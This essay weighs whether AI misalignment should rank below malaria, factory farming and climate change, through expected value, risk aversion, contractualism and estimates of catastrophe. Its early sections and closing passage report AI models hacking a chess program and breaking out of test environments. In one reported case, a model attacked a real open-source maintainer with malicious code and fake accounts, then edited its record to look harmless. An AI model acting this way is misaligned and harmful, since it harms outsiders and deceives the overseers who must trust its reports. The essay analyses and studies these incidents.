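# Whether AI misalignment deserves less priority than problems that matter regardless of AI outcomes

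## The argument and the terms it uses

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing the world's problems to decide which should get additional money or work. For about ten years, donors and researchers have disagreed about how to rank artificial intelligence (AI) among these problems. Some put the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI first. Others answer that malaria, factory farming and climate change should come first, because those problems are certainly real and will matter however AI turns out.

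A donor with $3,000 might have to choose between saving a child's life and funding AI safety research. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, some of them by preventing malaria, according to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the British careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The same money would pay for a short stretch of research into why AI systems do things that nobody asked them to do, but no one can say how many lives, if any, that would save. Graduates face the same decision about forty years of work, and so do people with established careers. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety.

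Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. This already happens. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* describes AI models that hacked a chess program into declaring checkmate after researchers asked them only to win the game. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

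Catastrophic misalignment is misalignment in very capable AI that ends in mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Nobody has seen this happen. 80,000 Hours expects the danger to come from systems with long-term goals, a good grasp of their own situation and abilities far beyond today's, since such systems would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR noted that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of an AI system seeking long-term power. 80,000 Hours replies that such evidence might not appear this early, which is fair, but it also means that its absence is weak evidence either way. People who call misalignment uncertain can therefore only mean the catastrophic kind.

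Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It may never arrive, or it may arrive without any catastrophe.

A problem's priority is how strong a claim it has on the next dollar or hour of work, not how bad it is in total. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes about 8% of the world's ill health to cancer and 2.7% to malaria. Cancer's larger share does not by itself mean that our donor should give the $3,000 to cancer research.

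The last term is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one project has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and another is certain to save 5. The expected value of the first is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 lives, which is twice that of the second, even though the first saves nobody 99 times in 100. Gowers applies the same calculation to AI, arguing that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, or a thousandth of the people now alive.

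### The argument for putting other problems first

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Malaria, factory farming, climate change and similar problems are certainly real and grave.
2. They will matter however AI turns out.
3. Catastrophic misalignment is uncertain. It may never happen.
4. When two problems are of similar importance, the certain one should come before the uncertain one.

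Therefore misalignment deserves less priority than those other problems.

Premise 2 answers the objection that advanced AI will either cure malaria or kill us all, so bed nets will be a waste either way. This objection comes up often on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In the thread *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* one commenter gave the natural answer that even if we knew artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) was five years away and would end all disease, many children would die of malaria in those five years.

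The argument goes wrong in premise 4, at the words "of similar importance". Importance is how much good one would do by solving a given share of a problem. One could measure it by the harm the problem would do if it occurred. Misalignment and malaria would then not be of similar importance, because human extinction would be enormously worse than malaria, so premise 4 would not apply to them. One could instead multiply the harm by its probability. The two problems might then be of similar importance, but misalignment would already have been discounted for being uncertain, and premise 4 would discount it again.

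So the argument needs a premise that its defenders usually leave out. They could say that catastrophe is so unlikely that misalignment is less important than malaria, even after counting the size of the harm. Or they could say that certainty deserves some weight of its own, apart from the odds. The first claim is a forecast and the second is an ethical claim, and a person could accept either without the other.

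### The counterargument

The reply from people who put misalignment first also has four steps.

1. A donor or worker should compare problems by marginal value: the good done by one more unit of money or work, given what others are already spending.
2. Marginal value depends on importance, and also on tractability (the share of a problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources) and neglectedness (how large a percentage increase one extra dollar or worker represents).
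3. An uncertain problem can therefore have a higher marginal value than a certain one.
4. Misalignment does. The expected harm is very large, few people work on it, and more work would reduce it.

Therefore the next dollar or hour should go to misalignment.

The 80,000 Hours version gives a 10% chance of solving all of a problem the same score as a project certain to reduce it by a tenth. 80,000 Hours adds that someone averse to risk might not value the two equally, but calls the equal score "a good approximation". This scoring rule contradicts premise 4 of the original argument.

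Someone who puts misalignment first can grant that malaria is real and terrible, that it will go on mattering, and that the AI catastrophe may never come. The first three steps of the counterargument show only that the original argument's conclusion does not follow from those facts. Whether misalignment should come first depends on step 4, an empirical claim that people who reason in exactly this way can reject. Another commenter in the same forum thread did so. He did not believe that a marginal dollar or hour spent on anything to do with AGI had any expected effect, whereas he could spend either productively on global health. He reaches the original argument's conclusion without claiming that problems that are certain to matter come first. 80,000 Hours offers him some support, conceding in its guide that it is much harder to know whether one is making progress on AI risk than on global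 health, pandemics or factory farming.

### Three different conclusions

"Misalignment deserves less priority" can mean that it deserves no attention, that it deserves less than problems such as malaria, or that it deserves less than it now gets. People often switch between these meanings, but the four premises support at most the claim that misalignment deserves less attention than other problems.

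The argument does not show that misalignment deserves no attention. That would require the risk to be negligible or that nothing can be done about it, and premise 3 is only that the catastrophe is uncertain. It also does not show that misalignment deserves less attention than it now gets, because no premise concerns current spending. A government could rank malaria above misalignment and still double its budget for both by taking money from road building.

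Surveys of AI researchers suggest that these combinations of views are common. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning whether they agreed with a set of statements about AI risk. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have believed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These two beliefs are compatible, since someone can think the subject deserves some attention but less alarm. The sample is small, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

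The larger survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is evidence against the view that AI safety already gets too much priority. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more priority than it had. The survey's definition of safety research was broad enough to include making machine-learning systems easier to interpret. Respondents were also not asked to rank the field against problems such as malaria, so they could want more safety research and still give all their spare money to bed nets.

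The opposing view should be described just as carefully. 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control over AI first, nearly tied with AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics. It also recommends work on factory farming, global health and climate change, which it ranks lower, and tells readers that an amazing opportunity on a lower-ranked problem is better than a mediocre one on a top-ranked problem.

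### Who holds the argument

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections to worrying about AI into six classes, one of which, "priorities objections", contains five objections. Three are about time: AGI is too far off, it will come slowly enough for us to prepare, and no path leads to it from current AI. The other two are "Something Else is More Important", which covers climate change, pandemics and social injustice, and "Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety", which covers bias, unemployment and opaque systems. The argument about malaria and factory farming belongs under "Something Else is More Important".

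Yampolskiy is not neutral about AI risk sceptics, whom he compares with people who deny climate change. He answers this objection in two sentences, saying that safe superintelligence might solve all the other problems and that AGI will probably arrive before the worst of climate change does. Neither point addresses present needs, such as those of a child who has malaria this year. A later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), adds war and corruption to the list of rival problems and names Mark Zuckerberg among those who have placed AI far down it. Its main reply is that we can work on AI risk and the other problems at the same time. That may be right for society as a whole, but a donor with a single $3,000 plainly has to choose.

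The general argument also has defenders among people close to effective altruism and AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff objected to 80,000 Hours' ranking because it puts "a hypothetical disaster over ongoing, tragic, and solvable human suffering", which comes close to combining premises 1, 3 and 4. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding (2018) replied point by point to a fellow altruist, Lukas Gloor, to find out what best reduces suffering. Gowers, who now advises Tsimerman's new safety institute, had climate change as his "anxiety of choice" until recently.

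A second group compares misalignment with other problems with AI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI is doing harm now and that constant talk of extinction has made matters worse. Ball (2026) makes the same complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making, makes the most developed case of this kind in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025).

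They say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they object that AGI and superintelligence receive "outsized" attention and that the movements most worried about them receive outsized resources. They conclude that misalignment deserves less than it now gets. They cite the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, but give no comparable figure for accountability work, so a reader cannot tell how lopsided the spending is. They would give priority to discrimination by algorithms, election misinformation, the conditions of the workers who train AI and the spread of data centres. They do not include problems unrelated to AI, such as malaria. In Yampolskiy's scheme this is a case of short-term AI concerns, and premise 2 fits it badly, because the harm that AI systems do depends a good deal on how AI turns out.

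Loi and colleagues doubt the numbers in the counterargument, and they also reject expected value as the way to set priorities. They point out that if even a 1% chance is multiplied by a virtually endless line of future generations, no present concern can compete. Some people do argue this way. *Against longtermism* quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews on a conference where he kept hearing that a tiny reduction in AI risk matters more than all work on poverty, because 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future. But the objection doesn't apply to Gowers's calculation, which counts only people who are alive today.

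They also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, a respectable view with a long history in ethics. If rights are limits on what we may do to people, our donor can give to either a malaria charity or a research group without violating them, and still has to choose between the two. The view would matter a great deal if someone proposed to advance AI safety by violating rights.

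Loi and colleagues don't rely on certainty alone either. They suggest that rights violations could erode democracy, that eroded democracies could fail to cooperate, and that the world could then be unable to deal with existential threats. They call this path to collapse about as plausible as misalignment. That may be true, but it is also just as speculative, and they grant that their broader claim about which risks such calculations overlook needs empirical research.

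Their best point is that the odds of AGI come from asking experts what they think about something that has never happened, whereas we know the odds of a coin because people have tossed coins many times. That objection applies fully to Gowers's figure of eight million lives, since his 0.1% is a supposition and nobody has measured how far a group of mathematicians can lower the chance of extinction.

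## What "certain" means and whether certainty deserves extra weight

Premise 4 of the original argument ranks problems that are certain above uncertain ones of similar importance. But a donor might be certain of three different things: that a problem exists, that the remedy works, or that her own contribution will make a difference. Premise 1 covers only the first. People who say they want to be certain of doing good usually mean their own contribution, but a problem can be certain to exist even when nothing anyone could do about it is certain to help.

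### Three kinds of certainty

Bed nets come closest to offering all three. Malaria exists, and in randomised trials in Africa insecticide-treated nets cut child deaths from all causes by about a sixth. But most of the children who sleep under a donor's nets would have lived anyway. Suppose $3,000 buys nets for 500 children and lowers each child's chance of dying by one in 500. The donor saves one life on average, but if the children's fates are independent, there is a 37% chance that she saves nobody. With $30,000, that chance falls to about one in 22,000. Her certainty comes from averaging over many children, so a small donor probably has less of it than she thinks.

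Climate change is as real as malaria. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, points out that climate researchers have reasonably trustworthy models and evidence of what earlier large changes in temperature did. Cutting emissions also works. But a climate campaign can only press a government to cut them, and the government may refuse or may have been about to act anyway. A $3,000 gift to the campaign will most likely change nothing, though very occasionally it will change a great deal.

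Pandemics have struck throughout history and another will come, though nobody knows when or from which pathogen. A stockpile of masks would help against an airborne virus but not against cholera, and the masks may deteriorate before either arrives. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is uncertain in three ways. Ordinary misalignment exists, but the catastrophic kind may never come. Nobody knows which research would prevent it, and any one researcher's work may turn out to be redundant.

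The public seems to recognize that a problem can be certain to exist and still have an uncertain remedy. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, asked 101 people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely six charities were to succeed. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, averaged 7.4. A pandemic charity averaged 4.3, an AI risk charity 4.2 and a charity that works to prevent nuclear war 4.1. Pandemics and nuclear weapons certainly exist, yet people rated the charities that deal with them about the same as the AI charity. These ratings measure what people believe about the charities, not how well the charities perform.

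A donor who insists only that the problem be certain can fund the nets, the climate campaign or the masks. If she insists on being certain of making a difference, she can fund only the nets. That rules out the climate campaign and most lobbying against factory farming, even though the original argument lists climate change and factory farming alongside malaria.

### Counting uncertainty once

We can include all three kinds of doubt in an expected value by multiplying the probabilities together. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of working against a problem that is certain to exist. Another addresses a problem that has a 20% chance of arising, and the project would have a 50% chance of working if it did. Each project has a 10% chance of doing good. If success would save 1,000 lives in either case, each has an expected value of 100 lives.

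A donor who halves the second project's score because its problem may never arise would be counting that doubt twice. Premise 4 involves the same double counting. A donor who accepts the 20% figure needs some further reason to halve the score.

### The sceptical prior

One possible reason is that the 20% was never reliable. Loi and colleagues objected that the odds of AGI come from opinion, not repeated trials. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky had made a more general version of this objection in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He imagined that he could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also made a wild guess that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If he took the guess literally, he would let the child drown.

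Karnofsky's solution was to combine every estimate with a prior, which is what one expected before seeing the estimate, and to give rougher estimates less weight. His model was a website that rates beers by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. Most people would intuitively choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 over one with three five-star reviews, and this rule also ranks the first higher, with a score of 4.70 against 3.97.

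He used bell curves for charities. Suppose experience gives a donor a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of the things she might fund do between −1 and 1 units of good. Someone then estimates that a new project does 10 units. The adjusted value is an average of 0 and 10, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is 99% below the estimate even though the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

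The adjustment is even larger when the error grows with the claim. If someone estimates a value of X with an error of X, the formula gives X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Karnofsky offered this as an answer to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginably large number of people unless he is paid. Anyone who gives the threat a fixed probability, however small, must pay once the number is large enough. Under Karnofsky's formula, a bigger threat should count for less.

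This is a good argument, but it probably doesn't support premise 4. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that hardly anyone disputes maximising expected value if it is calculated correctly, and that Karnofsky was really objecting to the use of unadjusted numbers. If so, applying the sceptical prior is part of estimating how important a problem is. A donor who has already lowered her estimate for alignment research, and finds that it still matches her estimate for malaria work, has no reason to lower it again.

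Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for Karnofsky and now runs the AI company Anthropic, thought Ord's reply was too quick. He read Karnofsky as saying that explicit calculations are so error-prone that people usually do better with intuition and rules of thumb. Premise 4 might be defensible as one of those rules, but only if it favored well-tested remedies. It would then give a climate campaign whose odds of success are a guess no more priority than alignment research.

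GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that, even after every adjustment, a donor should hesitate more over a probability when she is less sure of the reasoning behind it, so two projects with the same odds may deserve different treatment. Hesitating makes sense if more research would make the probability more reliable, but less so if it wouldn't, because the donor has to spend her money on something.

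How far to lower an estimate is also hard to settle. David Barry, another commenter, began with an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and supposed that this would put a charity in the best 5%. His prior for such a charity is about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Ord added that a bell curve is the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. If the prior allows for a few projects that are enormously better than the rest, a large estimate is lowered much less.

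In the case of AI, a sceptic should lower the estimates of the chance of catastrophe and of how much research would reduce it. Both are guesses, so the sceptical prior has real force there. The sceptic should not lower the figure of about eight billion people alive, which is well established.

A sceptical prior may still not lower the chance of catastrophe very far. Garfinkel observes that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it about a 10% chance while expecting that they would probably worry less if they understood it better. These attitudes are consistent, since someone might think that clear evidence would have a 90% chance of lowering her estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, which averages out at 10%. Researchers have gathered a good deal of such evidence about climate change but not about AI, so the worry remains.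 Garfinkel suspects that people who study extinction risks may worry so much about AI mostly because it is hard to analyse, but he also thinks it is coherent for them to put it first. Karnofsky has himself since turned to working on AI risk, so he evidently does not believe that a sceptical prior is enough to dismiss it.

### The certainty effect

People give certainty extra weight in psychology experiments. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of respondents took the sure 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, and 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. In this pattern, called the certainty effect, a drop from 100% to 80% puts people off far more than a drop from 25% to 20%, although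 both cut the chance of winning by a fifth.

The French economist Maurice Allais had described a similar pattern in 1953, with larger sums. Option A is a sure $1 million. Option B is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C is an 11% chance of $1 million, and option D is a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, cites Allais's proof that no expected-utility calculation yields both preferences, whatever value the chooser places on each prize.

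In 89% of cases, A and B both pay $1 million and C and D both pay nothing. In the other 11%, A and C are the same bet (a sure $1 million), and so are B and D (ten chances in eleven of $5 million). Someone who prefers A to B and D to C has therefore reversed her choice because of the 89% of cases in which it makes no difference.

It is reasonable to want to avoid the regret of turning down a sure million and ending up with nothing. But Kahneman and Tversky also tested a two-stage game in which players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage. Those who got through would receive either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, and they had to choose between these before the game began. Overall, this meant a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, the same as in the second choice above, yet 78% now picked the 3,000. Changing only the description reversed the majority's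 preference. That looks like a mistake even when the money is one's own, and it is harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake.

The certainty effect gives premise 4 little support, even if it is defensible. The extra weight applies only to certain outcomes, and a donor with a 37% chance of saving nobody doesn't have a certain outcome. Her choice between nets and research is more like a choice between a 25% and a 20% chance of winning, where people readily accept the lower chance for a larger prize. The appeal to regret is also weaker in her case, because someone else bears most of the loss if her project fails.

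It is also unclear whether donors who choose bed nets do so because the results are more certain. In their main experiment, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes let people in Britain give up to 75 pence to one of two charities, one with a reliable intervention and one with a long shot. Among those who gave anything, 84.7% chose the reliable charity. Most of the sample were risk-averse in a game played for their own money, but how risk-averse people were did not predict which charity they chose. Their choice was associated with how much impact they thought each charity had. Perhaps most of them believed that nets, deworming and cash transfers did more good. The sums were tiny and only 36% of people gave, so this is weak evidence about large donations.

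### Caution about the world and caution about one's own part in it

Caution can also be a settled attitude to risk. Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The expected number is higher at the second reserve, 50 compared with 49, but few people would call her irrational for going to the first.

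The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which Sheila is rational. Like an ordinary expected-value calculation, it starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, but it weights each improvement by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. For a cautious person, that function makes probabilities smaller. If it raises them to the power of 1.5, a 50% chance counts as about 35%, so Sheila values the gamble at about 35 birds and takes the sure 49.

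The implications for AI depend on what the donor is cautious about. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst states of the world from wanting to avoid having one's own actions do no good. These two kinds of caution can favor opposite choices. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of catastrophe, valued at 0, and a 90% chance of a good future, valued at 100. One project adds 1 to the value of the good future. Another cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.1%. Both raise the expected value from 90 to 90.9.

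A cautious donor might square the probabilities. If she is cautious about how the world goes, the first project gives a world worth 81.8 and the second a world worth 82.6, so she should try to prevent the catastrophe. If she is cautious about the difference she makes, she compares a 90% chance of adding 1 with a 0.9% chance of adding 100. After squaring, these are worth 0.81 and 0.0081, so the first project is better by a factor of a hundred.

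So a person who is cautious about the world has a reason to reject premise 4. She will pay more than the expected value for insurance against a disaster that may never happen. The exception is when something worse than extinction could happen, and Pettigrew's argument depends on that exception. In his model, humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years and a one in ten million chance of a billion miserable ones. Preventing extinction makes both a little more likely. Judged by expected value, donating to prevent extinction is an excellent use of money. But if a cautious donor raises the probabilities to the power 1.5, the miserable future counts for about five times as much as the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely. She should then donate to a hypothetical charity that would painlessly end humanity.

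Pettigrew does not recommend this. He thinks many readers will take it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions he started from, and he remains agnostic himself. Even on his numbers, a donor could try to make a long miserable future less likely instead of preventing any long future. Unlike an asteroid strike, a permanent loss of human control might begin a long miserable future, so alignment research could make the outcome Pettigrew's cautious donor fears most less likely.

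Philosophers disagree about whether a donor may be cautious on other people's behalf. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, holds that we may be risk-averse only in choices about ourselves, and that we should maximise expected welfare when the welfare of others is at stake. Pettigrew disagrees. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide for all of them whether to risk a dangerous stretch, when three would turn back and five would go on. He thinks she should turn back, because when people might come to serious harm, the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. If he is right, the more cautious among those whom an AI catastrophe would harm also deserve extra weight, which again favours insurance.

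The real support for premise 4 is caution about one's own contribution. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor, Evie, who has $1,000 and believes that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value. She also believes that her gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of deciding whether humanity survives. Many people in her position would give to global health instead and say they were avoiding risk. Greaves and colleagues answer that this makes sense only if the risk these donors care about is that they themselves will make no difference, and doubt that such a preference is really benevolent.

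One of their examples, put in terms of lives, depends on a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, ten people will live if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Project A saves ten more people either way, so 20 live on heads and 10 on tails. Project B saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, so 10 live on heads and 21 on tails. Both projects carry an even chance that only ten people live, and otherwise one more person lives with B than with A, so anyone who cared only about the people would choose B. A donor who wants to be sure of having made a difference may well choose A, because B might save nobody.

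Preferring certainty does more damage when many donors do it. Suppose that two donors can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does some slight harm, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. The risky projects rest on opposite assumptions, so exactly one of them will succeed. If both donors choose safe projects, they save four lives and do the harm twice. If both choose risky ones, they save four lives and do no harm. The same can be true of research. If ten funders each back a different approach, and one of the ten is bound to work, the group is certain to help even though no single funder can be sure of helping.

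Greaves and colleagues say much the same about ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. She will prefer bed nets to safety work if she wants clear odds of making a difference herself. If she wants clear odds for the world, ambiguity aversion may not help her choose, because humanity's chances of survival are already unclear and there is no particular reason to think that safety work makes them less clear.

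Greaves and colleagues allow that the cautious donor may want her life to be meaningful, and they stop short of calling her preference wrong. Most donors also can't check what their money achieved, so backing only what visibly works protects them from wishful thinking and persuasive fundraisers. That makes it a sensible personal rule. It gives her a reason to choose the nets, but it doesn't make misalignment a lower priority for everyone else, and it would steer her away from the climate campaign too.

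### Each person's own claim

Everything so far has assumed that one may add up benefits to different people, which contractualists deny. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to each person it affects, and different people's complaints cannot be combined. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author at Rethink Priorities argue that contractualists should generally favour the Against Malaria Foundation over efforts to prevent extinction.

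Their argument has three steps. The first comes from an example of Scanlon's. A technician is suffering electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup final for ten minutes. Contractualists say we should free him no matter how many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

The second step extends this to risks. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. One can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Removing theirs would save two lives on average, and removing hers half a life. Fischer and his co-author still think Amy probably has the stronger claim, because her prospects would improve much more than anyone else's. Because they measure claims by people's prospects before the event, they can also explain why a mass vaccination programme can be right even though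 everyone knows it will harm a few people.

The third step is to compare charities. Bed nets improve the prospects of some very poor people by a fair amount, whereas work to prevent extinction improves everyone's prospects by a tiny amount. Counting future generations hardly changes the result, because any particular possible person has almost no chance of ever existing.

The gap is huge with invented but plausible numbers. If $10 billion of alignment research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and every dollar contributed equally, a $3,000 gift would improve each living person's chances of survival by about one in 330 million. With the figures used earlier, the same gift spent on nets would improve each of 500 children's chances by one in 500, so a donor who accepts contractualism should buy nets.

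But the answer changes with the size of the budget. A government that spent the whole $10 billion on research would improve the chances of everyone, including the children who need nets, by one in 100. That is five times what a net does for each child. It seems odd that a large gift should go to one problem while the small gifts that make it up should all go to another. Fischer and his co-author concede that preventing extinction "clearly beats" work on global poverty, even for a contractualist, if the risk from AI is high enough and one can reduce it by enough. But they doubt that most people believe the numbers are that high.

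This is probably the best support moral philosophy offers for putting malaria first, but it supports helping people in great danger rather than preferring certain problems to uncertain ones. A climate campaign, like alignment research, spreads small improvements over billions of people, so it would also rank below bed nets. The argument barely applies to factory farming, because it concerns what we can justify to people.

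### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

A last reason to distrust uncertain problems is that expected value seems to favor them too easily. If value has no upper limit, then for any good you could do for certain, some gamble with a tiny chance of a good enough outcome has a higher expected value. Philosophers call the willingness to take all such gambles fanaticism. Evie's one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance is one such gamble, and so is paying Pascal's mugger.

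Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, using a chain of trades similar to this one. A donor is sure to save one life. Someone offers to reduce her chance of success by 1% and multiply the number of lives by a thousand. She would surely accept. The same person then keeps repeating the offer. After 2,000 trades, each of which looked excellent, her chance of saving anybody is about one in 540 million. To avoid this outcome, she must at some point turn down a thousandfold gain because of a 1% cut in her chance of success, or else deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives.

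Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, replaces expected value with stochastic dominance, the principle that favoured project B in the coin example. It prefers one option to another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. On its own, this principle cannot rank most gambles. Tarsney shows that when a person is already very unsure how good the world will be, as everyone is, it can give most of the same sensible advice as expected value while avoiding most of the paradoxes. A donor could then take ordinary risks for large benefits and still refuse the mugger.

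How much this matters for misalignment depends on which chance is tiny. Greaves and colleagues point out that in Evie's case it is the chance that her own gift makes the difference, not the chance that humanity goes extinct. With the invented figures above, our donor's $3,000 has about a one in 330 million chance of averting extinction, and she might be tempted to ignore such odds. But the $10 billion consists of some 3.3 million gifts of that size. If all the donors ignored such odds, none would give, and they would pass up a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, which they might gladly have paid for through a tax.

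The worry about fanaticism would be much more serious if even the whole $10 billion had only a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. The case for funding alignment research would then depend entirely on how much is at stake, as the case for paying the mugger does, and a donor could reasonably buy bed nets instead.

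## How likely catastrophic misalignment is

Hardly anyone denies premise 3 of the original argument, that catastrophic misalignment may never happen. But estimates of the risk range from about 0.1% to more than 20%, and a donor who believes it is 0.1% might reasonably spend her money differently from one who believes it is 20%.

Part of the spread comes from the number of things that would have to go wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the argument in six steps, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates and then attacks. In simplified form, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

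1. People will be able to build AI agents powerful enough to threaten human control.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Giving such agents the right aims will be much harder than building agents with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use.
4. Some agents with the wrong aims will seek power over people on a large scale.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost control completely.
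6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying all six gives the chance of catastrophe. Giving every step 80% results in a 26% chance, 50% results in 1.6%, and 20% results in about one in 16,000. So people who disagree moderately about each step can disagree enormously about the total. This method can understate the risk, though, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into more steps and slightly lowering each step's probability, and because some routes to catastrophe may skip some of these steps.

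Direct evidence from AI systems bears mostly on step 3 and a little on step 4. There are only forecasts for the loss of control itself.

### What AI systems have done so far

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, staff gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in July to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, a model left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35.

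In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but AISI's set-up made this behaviour more likely. Staff had deliberately left internet access on, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and given no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that there was no permitted way to finish the task. The prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed. Because of this set-up, the figure of nine runs in 43 doesn't show how often the model misbehaves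 in ordinary use.

The innocent explanation is that the model thought its targets were part of the exercise, and it did call them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the task just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 tries.

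Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently went ahead with attacks that they described as harmful when asked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

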